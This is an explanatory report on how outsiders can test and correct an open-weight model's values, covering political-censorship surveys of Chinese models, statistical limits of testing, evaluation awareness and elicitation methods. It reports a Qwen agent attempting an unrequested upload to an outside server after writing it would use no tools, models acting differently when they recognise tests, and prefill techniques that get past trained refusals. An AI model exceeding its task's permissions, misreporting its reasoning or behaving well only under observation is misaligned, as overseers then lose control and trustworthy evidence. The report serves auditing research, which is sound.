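# What outsiders can verify or correct about an open-weight model's values

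## What open weights include, and what it means to verify a model's values

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and in a language model they determine how the model continues any text it receives. Researcher Nathan Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) starts its timeline of important open-weight releases with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Releases from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and OpenAI (gpt-oss) followed. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on servers that outsiders cannot inspect, and the public can use them only through an app or a programming interface.

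Open-weight models are now popular and close behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the number of days an open-weight model took to match a closed model's score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Many people therefore have a practical reason to ask what values these models have and whether anyone besides their developers can check.

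A third party (anyone who neither built the model nor has the developer's private records) has to learn about an open-weight model mostly by experiment. The weights resemble a compiled program, which is complete and runs anywhere but is close to illegible. They are therefore only partly comparable to open-source software, whose code a programmer can read line by line to see what it instructs a computer to do. In an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published, supporters of open release make that comparison. They argue that open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and improve it, much as open-source software gained security from many readers.

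### From text predictor to assistant

A developer makes an assistant in stages, each of which changes the same set of numbers, called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds a network a huge amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. This value is near zero for a confident correct guess and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing documents but poor at taking requests, so it may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question.

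Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on pairs of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, the developer turns their preferences into a reward score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training can introduce refusals, the developer's preferred tone and political caution.

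Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training rewrites the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, contrary to the common picture of a removable filter added to a neutral core. The base model isn't neutral either, since pretraining text has its own norms and omissions. No separate part of the file therefore holds "the values" for an outsider to inspect or delete, and going back to the base model gives different values rather than none.

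Real filters do exist, but they run outside the weights. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, is censored both by a filter and by its training. As Lin describes it, software on the company's servers monitors prompts and answers in the official app, and interrupts or overwrites replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The downloaded weights don't include that software, but some of the censorship remains because the model learned it in training. A tester who uses only the app cannot tell whether the filter or the training produced a given refusal.

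### What the download holds and what stays behind

A typical release consists of large tables of unlabelled numbers, a short configuration file that describes how to assemble them into a network, and a tokeniser, which converts text to tokens and back. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each fills about 140 gigabytes. Storing the numbers at lower precision, called quantisation, reduces that to about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each, with some loss of fidelity.

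Outsiders who run the weights on their own machines can ask the model as many questions as their hardware allows, and no provider can cap the rate, log the questions or close the account. Mozilla puts the best model that fits on a single server ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor twenty-three points below. A hobbyist will therefore often audit a smaller model from the same family as the one companies deploy.

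Outsiders can also keep testing the same version of an open-weight model. A developer may change a hosted model without changing its name, but a downloaded copy of the weights stays the same unless someone alters it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of stable access important for independent replication and a guard against developers publishing only their best runs.

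Two further freedoms reach inside the model. Outsiders can record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text, and change them midway to see what happens to the answer. They can also fine-tune it, that is, train the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identifies these as the two research uses that mostly depend on having the weights, because closed services offer very limited versions of them or none. (The same freedom makes safeguards easier to strip out, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.)

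Developers usually don't release the training data, the training code or the results of internal tests. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for releases that include data and code as well as weights. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and open-source, since Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all. A few fully open projects publish everything, but they are exceptions. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Some developers also hold back weights. Alibaba released Qwen 3 without the base models for its 32-billion-parameter version and its largest version, as Lambert noted in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* on his blog, Interconnects. Without a base model, outsiders cannot compare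 the model before and after post-training to see what changed.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, supply the vocabulary for these differences:

- **Black-box access** lets an auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs.
- **White-box access** adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change to any internal number would shift the output) and the ability to fine-tune.
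- **Outside-the-box access** covers the information around the model, such as data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results.

They also recognise shades of grey between black and white, where an auditor sees some internal quantities, such as output probabilities, and not others.

White-box access to a model doesn't provide outside-the-box access, which includes access to its training data. An auditor with only the weights can mount strong attacks on the model but can't examine the data that shaped it. Casper and colleagues give several reasons for auditors to want records of a model's development. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. If auditors knew that an unrepresentative group of people had rated the model's answers, they would have a better idea of which biases to test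 for. Auditors can also judge a developer's repair much better with the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after.

Open weights give outsiders full white-box access but almost no outside-the-box access. This combination fits none of the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators. In their scheme, access to the model and information increase together, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The auditor of a downloaded model has the deepest access to it but little information. The auditor also has unlimited time, which is useful. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the public can start examining an open-weight model only after its release, when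 a bad finding can no longer keep the weights from spreading.

In May 2025, Lambert wrote that many Western companies refused to use Qwen and DeepSeek models even on their own machines, where the models cannot send data back to their makers. He had first thought this irrational, but came to see that the companies feared the outputs. A model might write code with hidden security holes, or exert "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems". He concluded that the developers cannot fully convince these companies unless they release the training data. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who shared the argument, called the closed data the "root problem" and made a stronger claim, that nobody can conclusively rule out such problems even with access to the weights.

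This seems right as a claim about certainty, though Lambert reported no evidence of tampering and thought the models of the time were very likely safe. His reasoning applies equally to an American model with closed data. Publishing the data would not settle the matter by itself, because someone would still have to search trillions of tokens and confirm that this data, and no other, produced these weights. Lambert also has a stake in the argument, since he works on OLMo, a fully open competitor, as he discloses. Even with these qualifications, having the weights is not enough for certainty. Closed data leaves a doubt of unknown size, which outsiders can try to reduce by testing.

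### Three meanings of "values"

What outsiders should test for depends on what "values" means, and people use the word for at least three different things. Willison remarked in passing that Qwen 3 has built-in opinions about the status of Taiwan, and an invented example along those lines shows how the three meanings differ.

A model's values can mean the *positions it expresses*, as when someone asks whether Taiwan is a country and it replies that Taiwan has always been part of China. They can also mean patterns in the *choices it makes across situations*. For example, an editor might have the model pick ten stories out of a hundred each week for a newsletter on Asian politics, and it might consistently pass over reports on Taiwanese elections, though nobody asks for its opinion. Finally, a value can mean an *objective* within the model *that drives* these positions and choices, such as consistently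 trying to make Taiwan's government look illegitimate. A model with that objective might also slant a translation, or put the election reports at the bottom of the page once the editor insists on including them.

A model's position, tendency and objective don't always match. A model may recite an official sentence about Taiwan and still pick the stories fairly, because training taught it little beyond that sentence. Lopsided choices may come from sparse training data about Taiwanese politics rather than from an objective. And a model with a political objective might give bland answers about Taiwan if they served that objective. So a transcript is good evidence of a position, and a long tally of choices is good evidence of a tendency, but neither is enough to establish an objective.

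### Four claims of rising difficulty

An outsider who reports on a model's values may be making any of four claims:

1. This flaw exists.
2. This flaw is gone.
3. No serious flaw exists.
4. The model's values match mine.

A single example can prove that a flaw exists. If a model once outputs the claim that nobody died in Beijing in June 1989, it can produce that falsehood, however many accurate answers it gives elsewhere. Open weights make this proof unusually strong because a sceptic can load the same file, use the same prompt and settings, and look for the same output. The example does not show how often the failure occurs or why. It also proves less about the model's objective than about its position, because one bad answer could have many causes.

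To show that a flaw is gone, a tester must show that a known behaviour doesn't appear anywhere it might, including in other phrasings, in other languages and in the middle of long tasks. The tester knows what to look for, but the behaviour can stop showing up in tests while the model still has the flaw. Casper and colleagues point out that the main way to repair a model with only black-box access is to train it further on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

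The claim that a model has no serious flaw covers every input and every kind of flaw, including kinds nobody has thought of, so testing can support only a small part of it. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from some pool and the model handles them all well. A model that failed on one prompt in a thousand would pass this test with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on that pool is below one in a thousand. At that level of assurance, a service that answers a million such prompts a day could still fail up to a thousand times.

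The bound also doesn't cover prompts outside the pool, which are nearly all possible prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just twenty tokens. A model with a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that stays dormant until one particular input appears, could pass every test the tester tries and still fail every time it receives that input. Casper and colleagues state the general rule that nobody can guarantee anything about a black-box system "using a finite number of queries without additional assumptions".

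White-box access partly gets around this, because a fact about the model's internals may hold for prompts that nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model suspected of pandering to its users' politics. Black-box testers can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. An auditor with access to the activations can test whether any classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If none can, the model has no internal signal on which to base the pandering, which is stronger evidence than any number of conversations. But a classifier may fail because it is weak, and Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and say that extending them to whole large models is an open challenge.

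To claim that a model shares their values, a person needs all of this evidence and a statement of what those values are. An official in Beijing and a journalist in Taipei could agree on every measurement of the newsletter model and still disagree about whether it has a flaw. Access to the weights would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about Taiwan.

Any claim a tester makes applies only to the file they tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how one release leads to fine-tuned versions, merges of several models and quantised copies, which people use without repeating the original evaluation. A result for the developer's file does not carry over to a 4-bit copy that someone else made and gave a slightly different name.

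Developers could help by testing, before release, how their models behave after other people modify them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the technical papers for most leading open-weight models include no such tests. It identifies only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that existing evaluation practice developed mostly around closed models and misses risks particular to open release. It proposes four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4), which call for developers to fit their testing to those risks. Of the 37 families of open-weight models it checked, released between the start of 2025 and April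 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none. The criteria assess the testing rather than the models, so a family that met none may still behave well.

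## Measuring the positions a model expresses

A model's expressed positions are easier to measure than its tendencies or objectives, because anyone can ask the model for them. As in an opinion survey, a tester writes questions that elicit a particular value, collects many answers and grades them by a fixed rule. Each step involves choices that affect the result, so two careful testers can reach different conclusions about the same model.

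### Questions, samples and grades

A value such as deference to the Chinese government is too vague to test until someone turns it into questions. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, describes how Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China, covering facts, opinions and principles, and let them answer in their own words. An answer leaned "pro-China" if it agreed with official positions, described the government in terms that look favourable from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sided with state authority on a question of principle. The definition makes its standpoint explicit, but someone who doesn't share it would have to regrade the answers.

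In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu relied less on their own judgment of what Beijing finds sensitive. They drew 145 questions from events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They marked 30 of the questions as less sensitive after checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on them. These 30 serve as a control, because a censored model should do worse on the sensitive questions, while a weak model would do badly on all of them.

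A score covers only the subjects its questions raise. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that US values persist in Chinese models, which can be true even of a model that follows Beijing's line on Taiwan.

A tester needs many answers to each question because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary. Pan and Xu held 100 separate conversations with nearly every model and asked all 145 questions in each, in random order, for a total of 14,500 answers per model and language. A hundred answers per question is plenty for measuring common behaviour. If a model refuses a question 36 times out of 100, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. A thousand answers would cut that to three, but wouldn't correct a poor choice of questions.

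Refusals are the easiest answers to grade. Pan and Xu searched short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and the results matched human and AI judgements more than 90 per cent of the time. They identified completely inaccurate answers by checking for key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. These results matched human judgement 83 per cent of the time.

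Slanted answers, in which a model responds but follows an imposed line, are harder to grade, and testers often use another language model to grade them. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a prompt for such a grader. The grader must return a score, an explanation and a category, such as refusing, reframing key facts, distorting them or lying.

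Automated graders' mistakes matter most when the behaviour being measured is uncommon. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* introduces a classifier that tells sanitised Chinese text from unsanitised text with 91 per cent accuracy. Suppose a model sanitises 50 answers out of 1,000, and the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds. It would correctly flag about 46 of the 50 sanitised answers, but it would also flag about 86 of the 950 unsanitised ones. The tester would report a rate of 13 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent, and nearly two thirds of the flagged answers would be unsanitised. Reading a random sample of the graded answers by hand would reveal the problem.

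### Two surveys of Chinese and other models

When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The five American models, from the Llama 2 and GPT families, each refused at most 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models.

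Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, others left out the main point, and a few were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu acknowledge that an answer like that could come from censorship or from ignorance.

Pan and Xu suspect that regulation explains much of the gap between Chinese and American models. Rules that took effect in China in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and services offered to the public must pass a security assessment. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which shouldn't have happened if the Chinese models were simply weaker. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the rules, also refused least. But Pan and Xu say that their study cannot establish a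 cause, and that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness equally well.

Most of the models in that study date from 2023. Vals AI's October 2026 study covers newer models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max, along with American, European, Canadian and Korean models. It scores each model from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and a mixed answer counts as zero. Readers can choose whether a refusal counts as zero, counts as +1 or is excluded.

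The way refusals are scored can greatly change a model's average. Suppose a model refuses 50 questions out of 100, gives 30 pro-China answers and gives 20 critical ones. If refusals count as zero, its average is (30 − 20)/100, or 0.10. If they are excluded, it is (30 − 20)/50, or 0.20. If they count as pro-China, it is (50 + 30 − 20)/100, or 0.60. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how refusals were counted.

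The models' political lean shows up mainly in slanted answers rather than refusals. Ozerov reports that DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse official positions instead. A tester who counted only refusals would therefore record an improvement in a model family that refused less but gave more slanted answers.

A model's country of origin also doesn't fully predict its answers. Asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

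The results also changed, sometimes substantially, when Vals AI made models answer yes or no instead of writing freely, and the models reasoned more often about which answer they were expected to give. Putting Chinese models inside a harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent with tools, typically reduced refusals, endorsements of official positions and the overall lean. A company that plans to use a model as an agent should therefore test it in a harness. The reductions may have occurred because Vals AI used harnesses for coding agents, which create a context far from the one in which developers trained the models to be politically careful.

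Vals AI also gave the models ordinary tasks that were only slightly political. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. This is harder for a user to notice than a slanted answer to a direct question, because the user didn't ask about Taiwan's status. Some retrained versions of Qwen scored lower on the scale but still sometimes showed the original lean.

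### Why the language of a question changes the answer

Most of the models that Vals AI tested, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when questioned in Simplified Chinese than when asked the same questions in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, also drew slightly more favourable answers than the traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

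A likely reason is that a model learns about politics from different texts in different languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence through six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They first searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long runs of words that also occur in news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites would leave most of the material in.

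Finding text in a public dataset doesn't show that commercial developers trained on it. Waight and colleagues therefore took 20-word phrases distinctive of state media, gave commercial models the first ten words and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included these phrases.

To test whether such text could change a model's answers, the researchers needed a model they could train, so they used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open-weight model trained on relatively little Chinese. They trained each copy further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web text. All three made the answers more favourable to China's government, and the scripted news had the strongest effect. A copy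 trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave more favourable answers in Chinese than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. This is the paper's best causal evidence because the researchers controlled the additional training text, but it comes from one small and fairly old model.

The other studies link the experiment to commercial systems less directly. GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the pattern held for questions that real users had asked. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with tighter media control. Waight and colleagues call this cross-national result correlational. They consider the influence so far indirect and unintentional, and Fortune (2026) cautioned that the evidence doesn't show Beijing deliberately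 manipulating American developers' models.

A model may also treat the user's language as a clue to the kind of answer the user expects, as Ozerov suspected. To test this, Vals AI told the models in their standing instructions that a company in a particular country was using them. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States, and naming the United States generally reduced Chinese models' lean towards China. A tester in London who asks only in English and names no country may therefore be misled about the answers a colleague in Shanghai would get.

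Pan and Xu found that language made less difference than a model's country of origin. Their results and those of Waight and colleagues can both be true, because Pan and Xu compared refusal rates, while Waight and colleagues compared how favourable the answers were. A developer can use post-training to make a model refuse a subject in any language, whereas a model can pick up a favourable tone from its pretraining text. A survey that measures only refusals or only favourability will miss part of the slant.

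Refusals also complicate the comparison between languages. *Model Audit*, a page on the Waight team's project website, describes a re-run on newer models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent of the prompts in at least one language, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent. Under the original method, a refusal typically lost to a substantive answer in the other language, so the team dropped those prompts from the re-run. Dropping them makes the comparison of tone cleaner but also removes the questions on which the models were most cautious.

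### What the weights add to a survey

Apart from the experiment on Llama 2, a tester could do all of this through an app or an API. Having the weights also lets critics retest a fixed version of the model and lets testers collect as many samples as their hardware allows. Pan and Xu, by contrast, could not obtain 100 conversations with Ernie Bot, a hosted model, at every setting they wanted.

A local copy also avoids a hosting service's filters. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that services could censor a single reply, a whole conversation or a user's account. Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the conversation.

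Outsiders who run the model themselves can read its next-token probabilities directly as well as sample its answers. If the model has a 0.7 per cent chance of starting its answer with "yes", a single calculation shows this, whereas sampling might need hundreds of attempts to produce one "yes". The tester can also write the opening words of an answer and see how the model continues. But these methods work best when the tester already knows which words to look for, and they don't give the total probability of a behaviour that could take millions of forms.

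The hardware can be ordinary. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) ran compressed copies of the 125-billion-parameter model of that name on a small desktop machine. The model uses only 6 billion of its parameters at a time, which makes it much faster than its size suggests. But survey results from such heavily compressed copies may not hold for the file Alibaba released.

### Bounding a rare behaviour

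Surveys work well for positions that a model expresses often. Something that happens once in many thousands of runs needs far more trials. The earlier example, in which 3,000 clean prompts bounded a failure rate at 1 in 1,000, is one case of a general rule. If a behaviour occurs independently with probability *p* in each of *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper bound is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

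*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes a hundred trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. At ten seconds each, those trials would take one machine 35 days.

The trials also have to be independent and come from the conditions that matter. Pan and Xu's 14,500 answers per model would give a bound of about 1 in 4,800 if they were independent, but they are 100 rounds of the same 145 questions. If a behaviour depends entirely on the question, the repeats add nothing, and a sample of 145 gives a bound of about 2 per cent of similar questions. Even 300,000 answers about history that don't show the behaviour would be very weak evidence of what the model does with access to a company's files.

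An incident in October 2026 illustrates these limits. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported it in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (2026). Its staff were running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an agent in an isolated test environment. They asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, but it instead tried to upload a test file to a storage location on Alibaba's cloud in Beijing. The environment blocked the attempt. Just before trying the upload, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload command contained a fixed test string, not the information the model had just gathered about the machine.

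In *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Constantin (2026) reports that Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. A re-run of the same prompt produced a correct rule. For a company whose agents take 10 million turns every week, that rate would mean as many as 100 incidents of this kind.

The clean re-run provides almost no reassurance, because a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls would almost certainly not appear in a second attempt. The rate is also uncertain when it is estimated from so few events. If a tester saw exactly one event in 100,000 calls, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. At 10 million turns a week, that means anywhere from two or three occurrences to more than 500. An average over many tasks can also hide a prompt on which the behaviour is much more common. Running the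 original prompt thousands of times would help to rule that out.

Cohere's researchers followed up in a different way, by giving the model the start of its own command and collecting hundreds of continuations. Constantin reports that adding one cue to the unfinished command raised the share of continuations that named a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5 to 23 per cent. Franzen notes that these tests don't establish how often the model would do this unprompted. That rate is the chance that the model starts such a command, multiplied by the chance that it then finishes it in the suspicious way. The tests supply the start, so they measure only the second chance.

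*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article in the German publication KIberblick, notes that Cohere published only one trace, which ends before the result of the upload. The addresses the model generated in the follow-up tests included hosts at Amazon and Microsoft as well as Alibaba. Cohere also published no comparison with other models, so its results don't show whether this behaviour is peculiar to Qwen. The company sells models that compete with Alibaba's and used the post to promote its own security practices, which is a reason to want an independent replication. To its credit, Cohere released the trace and a script that others can run.

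The word "secretly" in the headline of AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) suggests intent, but Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. Several developers whom Franzen quotes favoured innocent explanations, such as that the model was trying out the file-transfer tool involved in its assignment or repeating a pattern from training. But the task called for a detection rule, so an upload to an outside server went beyond the model's instructions.

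The behaviour seems most likely to be left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in practice environments that used its own cloud, the model could easily have picked up the habit of sending files there. More trials would give a better estimate of the rate but could not show whether the behaviour was intended, because an accidental behaviour and a planted one might occur equally often. The training records might show this, but Alibaba holds them. In the meantime, a company that runs the model as an agent can block every outside destination that the task doesn't require, as Cornelißen recommends for any agent.

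### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption may fail because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, which may lead it to behave differently. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A model trained on many exam-like questions may give the kind of answer that exams reward, much as the models in Vals AI's yes-or-no test reasoned about the expected response.

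Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour in a test shows that the model can misbehave, whether or not it recognised the test, while good behaviour is evidence of how it behaves under that kind of test. Suppose a model behaves well in 300,000 trials but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests. Only the other 30,000 resemble ordinary use, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every trial as a test, the trials give no bound on its behaviour elsewhere.

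Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that outside evaluators can no longer deal with this by black-box testing alone. Its most direct evidence comes from work with OpenAI on o3. When researchers removed passages about being in an evaluation from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The result is more than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, which standard black-box access doesn't allow.

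Reading a model's reasoning reveals awareness of being tested only when the model puts it into words. Anthropic's Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test 0.8 per cent of the time, while methods that read its activations found signs of awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. Those methods included probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a concept in a model's internal numbers. Written reasoning can also differ from what a model does, as when Qwen wrote that it would use no tools just before its upload attempt.

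Evaluators can also use activation steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction as it runs. When Anthropic used it to suppress representations of being in a test, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This suggests that the original test had understated them. But steering can also disturb other parts of a model's processing, so a tester would want to check that an equally large push in an unrelated direction doesn't have the same effect.

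Apollo Research has a stake in this argument because it evaluates models for leading developers and is asking for more access to them. Its evidence also comes from closed models, which may not behave like Qwen or Kimi. Still, it argues persuasively that a tester who sees only good answers cannot tell whether a model behaves well in general or only in tests.

Anyone with an open-weight model can do most of what Apollo Research asks developers to permit, including editing the model's written reasoning and steering its activations. Apollo also wants versions with weaker safety training, because that training may suppress a tendency without removing it. Developers rarely publish these versions, so outsiders usually have to make their own.

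## Getting a model to reveal what it was trained to withhold

When a model refuses a question or answers it falsely, a survey can't show whether the model lacks the facts or has them but doesn't state them. Pan and Xu faced this problem when a model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. Elicitation, which means getting a model to reveal knowledge or behaviour it doesn't show by default, can often show which is true.

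A model can hold knowledge that it denies as an assistant because it acquires the knowledge in pretraining and the denial in post-training. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, points out that pretraining text from the internet includes plenty of criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. Post-training uses a chat format, in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. It mostly teaches the model what to write after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When the same model continues an encyclopedia article about an event, it may write something quite different from its answer as an assistant.

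Anyone who runs the weights controls all the text that the model continues, including those markers and the first words of its answer. If a model starts a factual answer about the Tiananmen protests 1 per cent of the time and finishes 90 per cent of the factual answers it starts, ordinary questions will produce a full factual answer in 0.9 per cent of attempts. A tester who writes the opening words will get a full factual answer in 90 per cent of attempts. This shows that the model has the facts, but as with Cohere's half-written commands, it doesn't measure how often users see the behaviour.

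### Starting the model's reasoning

A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes out its thoughts before it answers, and a tester can write the first few words of those thoughts. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, tried this within days of R1's release. When they asked R1 what happened at the Tiananmen Square protests, it apologised and offered to talk about maths and coding. When they started its thoughts with "I know this", it described the protesters' demands, martial law, the army's use of force and a death toll estimated in the thousands.

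The technique also works on a large scale. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after filtering out any that other models flagged as harmful. R1 had skipped its reasoning on all of them, giving a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3 per cent of cases and refusing in the rest. The researchers then started its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", a phrase that often opens R1's reasoning on harmless subjects, and repeated the phrase if the model still didn't reason. R1 then reasoned and gave a full answer for 97.86 per cent of the prompts. The phrase has no political content, so it couldn't have supplied the answers.

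That figure counts full answers, whether or not they are accurate. Naseh and colleagues also compared the answers with those of R1-1776, a version of R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated the original R1's answer more accurate for 58 per cent of the prompts. It marked down one of the retrained model's answers for wrongly calling the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in 1989.

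The evidence that R1 censors because it skips its reasoning is weak. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. This model's reasoning was empty in 96 per cent of refusals, but when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

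Sometimes a tester can find what a model withholds just by reading its reasoning. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics drawn from articles that Chinese censors had removed. For 72 of them, about 11 per cent, the reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but the final answer contained none. This happened with none of the 20 control topics. The researchers used DeepSeek's own API, so a filter on the company's servers could have contributed.

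### Comparing the techniques on censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of these methods. Earlier tests, such as those in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025), mostly used secrets that researchers had planted. Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find because the extra training that creates them is so narrow. Censored models offer a more realistic test, and outsiders can still check the answers.

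The main experiments used two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. The researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their techniques and 90 to test them. Because a refusal counted as halfway between a true and a false answer, this selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over ones it refused. The scores don't measure how Qwen handles Chinese politics in general, and the techniques might rank differently on questions it always refuses.

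To build an answer key, Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times and split the answers into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct, which left more than 1,500 claims. Gemini then gave each of Qwen's answers an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and checked whether the answer stated, omitted or contradicted each claim in the key.

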